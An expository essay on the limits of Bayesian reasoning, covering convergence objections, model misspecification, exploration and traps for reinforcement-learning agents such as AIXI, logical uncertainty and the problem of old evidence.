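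No forecasting rule can avoid such failures on every sequence. An opponent could show tails whenever the forecaster gives heads a credence of 1/2 or more, and heads whenever she gives it less. Against Laplace's rule, this opponent would produce the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, starting with tails.

The philosopher Gordon Belot based an objection on these certainties in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013); "orgulity" means pride. Suppose Ines wants to know whether the digits on her screen will eventually all be 0. She is open-minded, in that whatever she has seen, some further digits would raise her credence above 1/2 and others would lower it below 1/2. Some sequences would therefore move her credence back and forth across 1/2 forever. Such sequences are "typical" in a sense that topologists use. If two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a sequence, the second player can always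 make it one of these. Yet by the convergence theorem, Ines must give credence 0 to the possibility that she will see any such sequence. Belot thinks a rational person should be allowed more modesty.

Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the argument assumes countable additivity, the rule that excludes de Finetti's infinite lottery. A Bayesian who rejects that rule may, but need not, doubt that she will converge to the truth. Huttegger (2015) keeps the rule but considers long finite series of observations instead of infinite ones. After any finite number of observations, Ines can give a positive credence to still being far from the truth, and she is certain only that she will converge to it in the limit.

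Topology may also be a poor guide to credence. If a coin is fair, the share of heads will almost surely approach 1/2, but the sequences in which it does so are topologically rare. Someone who knows that the coin is fair should surely ignore the topology. The topological objection has more force against someone who, like Ines, only assumes that she is watching a coin. But neither reply would improve her forecasts, because she could become modest about the long run and still give every digit a credence of about 1/2.

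### Widening or replacing the model

A survey by Esponda and Pouzo (2026), *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, opens with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. If he is right, including more demand curves in her prior would help Marta, but she can't expect to include everything.

Gilboa and colleagues object that if a prior covered everything that could matter, the agent would have nothing left to base it on. The prior would already cover any evidence that could help her choose it, so it would have to represent what she believed before she had that evidence.

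*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* also argues that an agent cannot contain a perfect model of a world that contains the agent, because computing that world would take more computation than the agent has. One commenter answers that an agent can sometimes identify a process without being able to simulate it. For example, a hidden function might take a network of points and report the size of either the largest group in which all points are connected to each other or the largest group in which none are. Both sizes are hard to compute for large networks, but the agent can find out which one the function reports by testing it on ten points that are all connected to each other, where the answer will be 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. Another commenter grants this but thinks such cases are contrived, and that no hypothesis class one could write down in practice would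 both be learnable and include an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though an agent may need only an approximation that suits its purposes.

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in 2013 that good Bayesian statisticians do not rely on the prior to contain the truth. They fit a model, use it to simulate new data, and compare the simulations with the real data. If the two differ in some important way, they change the model. Ines would have caught her mistake quickly this way. In 100 tosses of a coin with a bias near 1/2, she should expect the result to change from one toss to the next about 50 times, give or take 5, but she saw it change 99 times.

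Marta would notice her error too, because in her Berk-Nash equilibrium she expects 6.7 sales at $10 and gets about 2. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) makes the general point that if even the best-fitting models do not fit perfectly, each of them mispredicts what the agent observes after some action she actually takes. The paper therefore objects to treating such models as beliefs a player could keep holding, since her own experience contradicts them.

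A plan to replace the model after a failed check is a plan not to conditionalize, so it exposes Marta to Lewis's bookie. But his guaranteed profit is proportional to her prior credence in the evidence that triggers the change. If she is sure that a is 40 and b is 10/3, her credence in selling 2 units or fewer at $10 is about 1.5 in a million. The bookie could therefore secure less than two dollars for every million he staked, whereas Marta would lose $48 in each week that she wrongly charged $10, so the check seems well worth the incoherence.

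Checks also reveal only the kinds of misfit the statistician thinks to look for, and they do not supply a better model. Reserving some credence for "none of the above" does not supply one either, because that hypothesis assigns no probabilities to the data, and Bayes' rule cannot be applied without them. A statistician who chooses her new prior after looking at the data also risks counting the same evidence twice.

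### Updating more slowly, or for profit

Peter Grünwald's remedy keeps the model but makes the agent learn from it more cautiously. In tempered updating, the agent raises the probability that each hypothesis gave the evidence to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

new credence in H is proportional to P(E | H)^η × P(H).

If η is 1, this is ordinary conditionalization, and if η is 0, she learns nothing. Grünwald chooses η by testing which value would have best predicted the data so far. He and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 why this can help. They generated data in which some points were much noisier than others, and had a Bayesian learn from the data using models that assumed equal noise everywhere. Tempering stopped her from favoring needlessly complicated models that predicted badly over an available simple one that predicted well.

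Tempering can again expose an agent to a Dutch book. If Nora tempered with η = 1/2 after seeing heads, her credence in the weighted coin would rise to 0.55 instead of 0.6. A bookie who knew this could guarantee himself about 3 cents on a $1 ticket. Nora's model is correct, so she would risk this loss for protection she did not need. Tempering also cannot help the bettor who considers only biases of 0.45 and 0.9, because he would still converge on 0.45, only more slowly.

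Massari and Newton's remedy does change it. They replace the probability that a model gave to each result with a number based on how much money someone following the model would have made. The bettor then comes to believe in a bias of 0.9, bets on heads and wins 70 cents a toss. But a belief that suits one bet may lose money on another. If someone offered him an 85-cent ticket that pays $1 on heads, he would buy it, although it is worth only 70 cents. The method works best for an agent that will keep facing the same decision.

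### More than one prior

Someone who doubts her prior could also use several priors. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 rule, she calculates each option's expected utility under every prior and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. In Truman Bewley's alternative, she prefers one option to another only if it is better under all the priors, which leaves gaps in her preferences like Leo's. Gilboa and colleagues think such models can represent a person's evidence more faithfully in cases like the stranger's coin.

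Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning based on this idea, for research on AI alignment. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For instance, an agent could believe that every second digit in a sequence is 1 without any view about the others. She can learn this even if the other digits follow a rule too complicated for her to represent.

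*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the approach with a bet against Omega, an imaginary agent very good at predicting people's answers. Omega picks one of two yes-or-no questions, and the player may answer it or decline. The correct answer to each question is equally likely to be yes or no. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice does not depend on how he would answer. He thinks he has at least an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain 5 cents or more. But Omega picks a question Bob would get wrong if there is one. Bob wins only if he would get both right, which happens one time in four, so he loses 47.5 cents on average.

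Ingrid, who is infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers she plans to give, some of these ways would make her lose on average, so she declines. The essay calls Bob's bets a Dutch book, but his loss, like Larry's, is certain only on average over many rounds. Bob could also avoid it if his prior included the hypothesis that Omega responds to his answers. The essay describes that as an odd causal structure for him to believe in, though it is roughly the true one in this story. The example shows that Ingrid's caution can make up for a missing hypothesis, but it does not rule out a single prior that contains that hypothesis.

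If Omega chose at random, her caution would make her turn down 5 cents a round. Agents with sets of priors may also pay to avoid free evidence, as in the boxing example, and may not want to carry out their earlier plans. Kosoy and Alexander Appel designed an update rule that avoids the second problem by tracking what the agent would have received if she had observed something else. The agent stays dynamically consistent but gives up consequentialism, because her choices depend partly on what might have happened.

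Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, proposes that an agent should become cautious only when its models do badly. The agent updates its credences in the models by Bayes' rule. To evaluate an action, it imagines an adversary who can replace each model's probabilities with less favorable ones but incurs a penalty that increases with the divergence from the model. The penalty is smaller when the models have explained past data poorly, which makes the agent more cautious.

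Suppose the bettor who believes in a bias of 0.45 can take 40 cents for certain instead of guessing. As an ordinary Bayesian, he expects 55 cents from betting on tails, so he refuses the safe money and earns 30 cents on average. Under Lanzani's rule, he grows more wary as he sees more heads than his models can explain. If he judges the fit of his models as a good statistician would, his long-run average will not fall below 40 cents. If one of his models had been true, his worry would have faded and cost him nothing in the long run. Lanzani proves that only this way of judging fit guarantees both results. The rule requires him to violate the independence axiom, but in this example he would earn less by satisfying it.

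The rule does not always stop an agent from switching back and forth between policies. A central bank may find that its models explain the economy well under a conservative policy and become confident enough to try a more aggressive one. The models then predict badly, and the bank returns to the conservative policy until it regains confidence.

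## An agent afraid to explore: a prior that prevents its own correction

Vera lives alone on an island and expects to live forever. Each day she can eat roots or red berries. Roots are worth 0.5 a day to her and always will be. The berries would be worth 1 a day, but she has never tried them. She has a prior credence of 0.4 in the truth and 0.6 in the hypothesis that the first berry would kill her and end all reward.

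By her credences, the expected value of trying the berries is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 a day, less than the 0.5 she gets from roots, so she eats roots. The value of roots is the same under both hypotheses, so eating them doesn't change her credences, and she makes the same choice the next day. She never eats a berry and so never learns that berries would have given her twice as much.

Ines and Marta missed the truth because their priors excluded it. Vera's prior gives it 0.4, and a single berry would raise that to 1. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't help her, because she could lose everything by gathering this evidence. She doesn't try a berry because that loss would be permanent. If a bad berry meant losing only one day's food, she would try one. Suppose each day counts 99% as much to her as the day before. Trying a berry would then be worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about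 0.70.

### AIXI and the universal prior

Computer scientists study choices like Vera's under the name of reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and acts again. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after everything that has happened so far. The value of a policy is the expected weighted average of its future rewards,

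V = (1 − γ) × (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...),

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 0.5 on every step has a value of 0.5.

In 2000, Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealized agent that starts out knowing nothing about which environment it is in. Its prior covers every environment a computer program could simulate. Ray Solomonoff had proposed such a prior for prediction in 1964. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight proportional to 2 to the power of −K, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. Any prior that gives all of these environments positive weight is called a universal prior. AIXI conditionalizes on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of a very capable agent.

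AIXI would not make Ines's mistake, since "alternate 0 and 1" is a very short program. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but it may stay wrong about actions it never takes. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. But another agent may do better in any particular environment.

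The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. For pure prediction, the choice of language matters little in the long run, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's main example is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy you like. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with the policy of doing nothing. The construction has four steps:

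1. Start with any universal prior.
2. Describe one more environment, called "hell". As long as the agent does nothing, it produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that the original prior predicts. Once the agent does anything else, every reward is 0 forever.
3. Make a new prior that gives hell a weight of 0.99 and the original prior a weight of 0.01. Every environment keeps at least a hundredth of its old weight, so the new prior is universal too.
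4. Compare the agent's options. If it does something, it gets 0 with probability 0.99 and at most 1 with probability 0.01, so acting is worth at most 0.01.

AIXI will therefore do nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing. While it does nothing, hell and the original prior make identical predictions, so no observation can change the odds between them. The same construction works for any policy a computer could carry out and any threshold above 0.

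A dogmatic AIXI can fail at very easy tasks. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and its prior makes it expect hell if it leaves a policy that gets only every third digit right. It will keep following that policy and earn a third of the available reward, while random guessing would earn about half. If it cared only about the next reward, it would predict well, because the prospect of hell later would not affect its choices.

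Another of Leike and Hutter's priors makes AIXI indifferent. Suppose the agent has two buttons and cares only about its first 100 steps. The prior assigns equal probability to every way of swapping the buttons' effects during those steps. It is still universal, but the agent expects the same total reward from every policy, so every policy is optimal.

These priors also undermine a measure of intelligence that Hutter proposed with Shane Legg. It scores a policy by its average value across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the test, but with a dogmatic prior its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. For some choices of the test's prior, a policy that does nothing gets almost the maximum score.

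Such a prior is hard to dismiss on the grounds that nobody would choose it. Leike and Hutter agree that the languages behind their examples are unnatural, but they have no general way to identify a natural one. In the 99-to-1 example, ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits to run in the dogmatic language. We could require that a language be easy to translate to and from some reference language, but then we would have to choose the reference language. By Cole Wyeth's test, the choice of language would matter less if AIXI could correct a bad choice by learning, but a dogmatic AIXI cannot.

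An agent can also stop exploring without any threat of hell. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent has a credence of 0.5 that this step never comes and 0.25 that it has come by the start. Trying the second action immediately is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action, so the agent should explore early on.

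Now suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0. Its credence that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt would be worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent returns to the safe action for good. If the other action starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent will lose half the available reward from then on, even though its prior gave that possibility some weight and is not obviously unreasonable.

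### A standard that every policy meets

AIXI did seem to have one guarantee that held under any universal prior. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. This means that no other policy weakly dominates it by doing at least as well in every environment in the class and better in at least one.

Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. To dominate the policy of doing nothing, a rival must differ from it, so after some history the rival acts and the idle agent does not. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing at that point and 0 forever to any other. The idle agent does better there, so the rival does not dominate it. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", and every policy has enough of them to rule out domination by any rival.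 *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to policies that choose at random.

Many of the arguments for consistency treat choosing a dominated option as a fault. But no policy is dominated across the class of all computable environments, so this standard cannot separate good policies from bad ones there. Ruth is still at fault for buying both rain tickets, because her story fixes what each ticket pays. Dominance can rule out a choice only if the agent already knows enough about the consequences to exclude the buddy environments.

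### Doing as well as possible in the end

We could instead ask an agent to learn. Suppose the agent has reached a certain point in its history. Its shortfall is the difference between the highest value that any policy could achieve in the true environment from there on and the value of the agent's own policy. Vera's shortfall is 0.5 every day. Theorists use several standards based on this quantity, each relative to a class of environments:

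- A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, its shortfall goes to 0 with probability 1 as it acts.
- It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if its average shortfall so far goes to 0 with probability 1.
- It is *asymptotically optimal in mean* if its expected shortfall goes to 0.
- It is *self-optimizing*, with respect to some other policy, if its shortfall goes to 0 with probability 1 on the histories that the *other* policy produces.

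An agent might know which of two levers is better but still pull the worse one on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It meets the weak standard because its mistakes become rare, but not the strong one, because each mistake loses as much reward as the last.

In 2002 Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments and a given earlier policy, then the Bayes-optimal policy is too, a property Kim and Lee (2026) call remarkable in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. But no policy is self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments. For example, suppose Vera inherits the diary of someone who ate only roots. The diary would be the same whether the berries are nourishing or deadly, so no policy for using it could be right in both cases.

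The other standards are achievable in that class, though AIXI does not meet them. Laurent Orseau showed that it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. These agents do better:

| Agent | When it explores | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | When exploring has the highest expected value | None of the asymptotic standards |
| Thompson sampling | Whenever the environment it has drawn at random calls for it | Optimal in mean |
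| BayesExp | When it expects to learn more than a threshold that shrinks over time | Weakly optimal |
| Inq | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | Strongly optimal |

(The last two results require some conditions on how the agent discounts the future.)

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws an environment from its credences, acts as if that environment were the true one until it has covered most of the future it cares about, and then draws again. If Vera did this, she would have a 40% chance of trying the berries at each draw, and a 99% chance of having tried them after ten. In general, the agent's credence in the true environment never goes to 0, so it keeps drawing that environment and becomes familiar with the best policy. If it draws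 an environment in which some other policy would do better, it tries that policy and finds that it doesn't. The agent does not meet the strong standard, because it may keep checking whether a closed path has opened, and each check loses it some reward.

A Bayes-optimal agent need not explore this much because it discounts the future. When it explores, it gives up reward now for a benefit that may come too late or be too unlikely to make up for the loss. Leike and colleagues give an example in which it seems right not to explore. Suppose a machine has 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever forever, while Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one. Over the first 100 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent misses a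 total reward of 1, and Thompson sampling misses about 50. Few people would prefer Thompson sampling here, even though the Bayes-optimal agent is never asymptotically optimal.

Bayes-optimal agents do reach the strong standard in some narrower classes of environments. Leike and Hutter mention those in which the agent can get from any state to any other, provided that it becomes more patient without limit over time. The agent can then recover from any mistake, and the steps it loses matter less and less.

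### Curiosity and the cat

Vera's caution looks foolish because we know the berries are good. Suppose instead that the berries are deadly on 60 of 100 islands like hers. Her prior then matches the odds, and her policy is better because people who try the berries will average 0.4 a day, while people who stick to roots will get 0.5. Her reasoning is the same in both cases, so no internal standard can distinguish them.

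The berries are an example of a trap, a part of the environment that an agent can enter but not leave. Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, because it measures the agent's shortfall against the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up. If the berries killed Vera, no policy could earn her anything afterwards, so her shortfall would be 0 and she would count as optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case there is treasure inside.

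Cohen and colleagues formalized this worry as a theorem. They assume that no course of action in the true environment earns close to the maximum reward forever. Then, for any event you can describe, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either bring it about or lose the ability to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or reach a point after which it never again has a recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation. They point out that, as staff at mental hospitals know, even a pen gives people the means to harm themselves, so someone with no such means has lost a great deal of ordinary ability.

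The proof depends on a lemma that such an agent must try everything again and again. An agent might have jumped off a cliff 1,000 times, survived, gained nothing and decided to stop. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but grants maximum reward forever after the 1,001st jump. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must jump again, and the same argument applies after every jump. If each jump has a 1% chance of killing the agent, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is less than 1%, and its chance of surviving forever is 0.

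A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents if the opportunities for destruction come up often enough. Vera's island violates the assumption about rewards, because the berries would give the maximum reward forever. But Cohen and colleagues note that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time behave this way even when the assumption fails.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. AIXI may likewise decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk, and the paper calls this reasonable. That seems right as a general defense of caution, but it does not justify the dogmatic prior, under which an agent might refuse to do anything.

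### Between recklessness and dogma

Requiring an agent to succeed in every computable environment seems too strict, since some such environments reward the next jump off a cliff. Requiring only that it follow the best policy according to its own prior is too weak. Recent work has mostly made one standard or the other easier to meet.

Kim and Lee's agent, called AIQI, does not model its environment. It predicts its own future rewards, usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and acts at random at a small fixed rate. Kim and Lee proved that its shortfall eventually stays below any margin chosen in advance, if its hypotheses include the correct account of its own future rewards. No deterministic agent can get its shortfall below 1/4 in every computable environment. But if Vera acted at random on 2% of days, choosing roots or berries with equal probability, she would have about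 a 97% chance of eating a berry within a year. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also suggests adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, to remedy bad priors, but this exploration carries the same danger.

Kim and Lee also proved that AIQI eventually comes close to the best possible value by AIXI's standard, which is expected value under a prior over the same environments. So the explorer and the Bayesian need not disagree about how to act in the long run, given what the explorer has learned by then, although they do disagree about how much risk is worth taking before that point.

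*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI to agents that pursue goals other than reward. It acknowledges that objective guarantees are hard to prove for such agents, because an agent meant for a vast range of environments cannot rely on the usual simplifying assumptions.

One such assumption is that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that has behaved badly so far loses less and less over time by switching late to the best policy. In these environments, and with suitable discounting, Thompson sampling's average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. This guarantee is much better than asymptotic optimality alone, which compares the agent only with the best it can still do. But an agent that does not know whether its environment is recoverable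 cannot safely find out by experiment.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more that way, and otherwise follows the best policy by its own credences. They proved that the probability of handing over control goes to 0, and that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. They also tested it on a 10-by-10 grid, where about a fifth of the squares held traps that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee scored higher than the mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, while leaving about 7% of its steps to the mentor. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other agents, since none of them had a mentor who knew where the traps were.

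Even with this guarantee, Mentee could walk into a trap while following its own best guess, and it might never discover anything that the mentor doesn't try. If Vera's mentor also ate only roots, she would learn nothing about the berries. Cohen and colleagues don't know of a stronger guarantee that would avoid dooming the agent, and they leave open whether one exists.

A real castaway would probably look for a safer test. Suppose Vera can feed a berry to a rat, and she thinks the rat will die with probability 0.9 if the berries are deadly to her and 0.1 if they are not. If it survives, her credence that they are deadly falls from 0.6 to about 0.14, and she should eat them. Before the test, she expects 0.65 a day from this plan, compared with 0.5 from roots alone. She still accepts some risk of death, but much less than if she tried a berry without the test.

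Under a dogmatic prior, picking a berry for the rat would count as leaving the policy, so she would expect it to end all reward. This suggests a way to tell caution from dogma. A cautious agent's prior connects dangerous actions to safer ones that provide evidence about them, while a dogmatic prior treats every departure as equally fatal. This test is incomplete because some real dangers can't be tried on a small scale. The probability axioms also don't require a prior to contain such connections.

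## A digit of pi and the orbit of Mercury: learning by thinking

Someone offers Hana a ticket that pays $1 if the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. She has no computer and no shortcut for finding the digit, so her credence that it is a 7 is 0.1, and she will pay up to 10 cents. Her credence violates the probability axioms, even though it seems sensible. The digits of pi follow from its definition, so "the digit is a 7" is either a logical truth, which requires a credence of 1, or a logical falsehood, which requires a credence of 0. Philosophers call the requirement to be certain of every logical truth *logical omniscience*.

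Vera had to eat a berry, or feed one to a rat, to learn anything about berries, whereas Hana could find out the digit with pencil and paper, without observing anything new. A coherent agent can't learn by calculating, because it is already certain of every result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, or because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even and we haven't done the calculation. Bayes' theorem covers the coin toss but not the digit, because a Bayesian must be at least as confident of any consequence of "1 + 1 = 2" as of "1 + 1 = 2" itself, and every mathematical truth counts as a consequence.

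Leonard Savage, who had derived credences from preferences, raised this problem against his own theory in 1967. He wrote that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to calculate it to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to a paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) calls this Savage's challenge.

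### A stooge and some impossible worlds

I. J. Good, who proved that free evidence is worth having, suggested a way around the problem. He imagined a statistician who tells her assistant, the Statistician's Stooge, to keep some information from her. Seidenfeld and colleagues apply the idea to a statistician who knows that pi begins 3.14159 and wants the next digit. The Stooge picks random points inside a circle and reports how many land in a certain region. He doesn't tell her that the region is a square with its corners on the circle, which covers 2/π of the circle's area.

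She can therefore treat the region's share of the circle as an ordinary unknown quantity. Suppose she starts out considering every share equally likely, and the Stooge picks ten quadrillion points. She can then be more than 99.9% sure that the share is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that the share is 2/π, so he can tell her that, by her own credences, the sixth decimal of π is almost certainly a 2.

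She stays coherent throughout, but only because she never finds out what she is estimating. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that it is unclear how she could arrange this in general. To choose a suitable substitute for the digit, someone has to know exactly which mathematical facts she is overlooking.

Ian Hacking's answer, also from 1967, changes the standard instead. Whether a loss counts as certain depends on which cases count as possible, as with the bet that water is not H2O. Hacking counted those that the person has not yet ruled out. Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) develops this into a full theory. A world is "personally possible" for Hana if nothing she has observed, proved or otherwise worked out excludes it. Some of these worlds are logically impossible, such as one in which the digit is a 7 when it is really a 3. If she buys the ticket for 10 cents and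 the digit is a 3, she was bound to lose. But she had not ruled out winning, so she is not incoherent by this test.

The test becomes more demanding as she reasons. Suppose she has credences in three claims, which she met on separate pages of a puzzle book:

- A: the digit is a 7.
- B: the digit is an 8.
- C: the digit is greater than 6 and less than 9.

| What Hana has noticed | What her credences must satisfy |
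|---|---|
| No connection between the claims | Each is between 0 and 1 |
| C is true exactly when A or B is | C is at least as high as A and as B, and no higher than their sum |
| Also, A and B can't both be true | C equals A plus B |

Pettigrew shows that the usual betting and accuracy arguments support each row once we apply them to the worlds she still considers possible. He also derives an updating rule that amounts to conditionalization even when she had no credence in what she learns. She needs that extension because noticing how C relates to A and B is different from learning that A, B or C is true.

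Hacking's standard looks too easy to meet, because someone who never reasons rules out almost nothing and so is hardly ever incoherent. Pettigrew follows Hacking in answering this objection with Good's own theorem about evidence. Suppose Hana's ticket costs 8 cents. If she buys it without calculating, she expects to gain 2 cents. If she calculates the digit first, there is a 10% chance that she will learn the ticket wins and buy it, gaining 92 cents. Otherwise she keeps her money, so she expects to gain 9.2 cents. The calculation is therefore worth 7.2 cents to her, and she should do it only if it costs less than that. If the stakes were ten thousand times higher, it would be worth $720, which would give her a good reason to find a computer.

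This explains well why we criticize some kinds of ignorance and not others. A logic teacher who is unsure whether "neither A nor B" implies "not A" could work it out in a second, so she has no excuse. A student who has just learned truth tables may reasonably be unsure of a harder formula until he has completed its table. A being that could think without spending any time or effort would have to be logically omniscient, but it would not have to know the weather in Lima, because looking would still take time or effort.

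It doesn't fully answer Savage. Hana had to work out that the calculation was worth 7.2 cents, which also took some thought. If she always had to check first whether thinking was worth it, she would never begin. At some point she must start or stop thinking without having justified it, and she can't use the theory to decide when.

### A program that does the opposite

Anyone with enough time can compute any digit of pi, but no amount of computing power could make a reasoner fully coherent about arithmetic. Such a reasoner would need a procedure that takes any arithmetical sentence and, after a finite time, returns a probability. That probability would have to be 1 if the axioms of arithmetic prove the sentence and 0 if they refute it.

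We can defeat her procedure with a short program called Contrary. Contrary runs the procedure to get the probability of the sentence "Contrary will print YES". (A program can refer to its own code by a standard programming trick.) It then prints NO if the probability is above one half, and YES otherwise.

Suppose the procedure returns 0.9. Contrary then prints NO, which anyone can prove by following its steps, so the axioms refute the sentence and its probability should have been 0. If the procedure returns 0.3, Contrary prints YES, which anyone can prove the same way, so the probability should have been 1. The procedure is wrong about this sentence whatever it returns.

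A procedure that keeps revising its answers can do better. It could search for proofs forever and raise its credence in each theorem to 1 when it finds a proof. It will eventually be right about each theorem, but there will never be a day when it is right about all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen features that people have wanted from such a reasoner, and some of them conflict. For example, a computable procedure whose credences approach coherence in the long run can't also approach certainty in every true generalization about the whole numbers as it checks more and more instances.

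### Evidence that everyone already had

In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The unexplained part is about 43 seconds of arc per century. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated that his new theory, general relativity, implied that amount. Physicists counted this as strong evidence for the theory, and they seem clearly right to have done so.

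Bayes' theorem seems to give them no reason. By 1915 every astronomer was practically certain of the orbit, so P(E) was 1, and P(E | H) was 1 as well. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in general relativity who conditionalized on the orbit would get

P(H | E) = 1 × 0.3 / 1 = 0.3.

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty in 1980, and it became known as the problem of old evidence. It could not arise for an ideal Bayesian, because she would have had general relativity in her prior all along and would have raised her credence in it when Le Verrier published.

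Daniel Garber answered in 1983 that Einstein did learn something in 1915. He learned that the theory *implies* the orbit, which is a fact about logic and mathematics. If a physicist can be uncertain of such a fact, he can conditionalize on it. Suppose a physicist who is certain of the orbit has these credences before the calculation:

| | Theory implies the orbit | Theory does not imply it |
|---|---|---|
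| Theory is true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Theory is false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

His credence in the theory is 0.3. When he learns of the implication, he drops the right-hand column, and his credence rises to 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5.

Pettigrew explains why the implication has to be a separate claim. The physicist already knew the orbit, so he gave a credence of 0 to the case in which the theory is true and the orbit is different. If the calculation only ruled out that case, it would change nothing.

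Garber showed only that the calculation can support the theory. If the table had 0.1 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.4 in the bottom row, learning the implication would lower the physicist's credence in the theory from 0.3 to 0.25. The axioms allow those numbers. Later writers, including Jeffrey in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, looked for further conditions that would exclude them. Jeffrey preferred to speak of a "new explanation of common knowledge".

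Garber's answer doesn't cover a student who learns general relativity and its account of Mercury in the same lecture, and so is never uncertain whether one implies the other. Mercury's orbit still supports the theory for her, though no calculation has changed her mind. Colin Howson proposed asking how confident she would be in the theory if she had not known about the orbit. This seems closer to what we mean by good evidence, but it is often unclear what else she would have believed in that case.

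### Theories nobody has thought of

Garber's physicist had a credence in general relativity before he did the calculation. In 1859 nobody had one, because nobody had thought of the theory. Ines could have seen that the digits on her screen alternated if she had included that simple pattern among her hypotheses, but no nineteenth-century astronomer could have included curved spacetime.

A common proposal is to reserve some credence for "none of the above", often called the *catch-all*. When a new theory appears, its credence comes out of the catch-all. Bayes' rule can't update this reserve, as we saw with Marta, and the reserve may also be too small. An astronomer who had put 0.1 on "something else" could give general relativity at most 0.1, however well it explained Mercury.

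In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a more flexible rule called *reverse Bayesianism*. Suppose an astronomer has considered two explanations of the anomaly, and gives a credence of 0.6 to an undiscovered planet close to the Sun and 0.4 to a cloud of dust. She then hears of general relativity and gives it 0.5. The rule keeps the odds between the old explanations at 3 to 2, so the planet now gets 0.3 and the dust 0.2. It is called "reverse" because if she later ruled out general relativity and conditionalized, she would return to 0.6 and 0.4. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about preferences, much as Savage derived credences. It doesn't determine how much credence the new theory should get.

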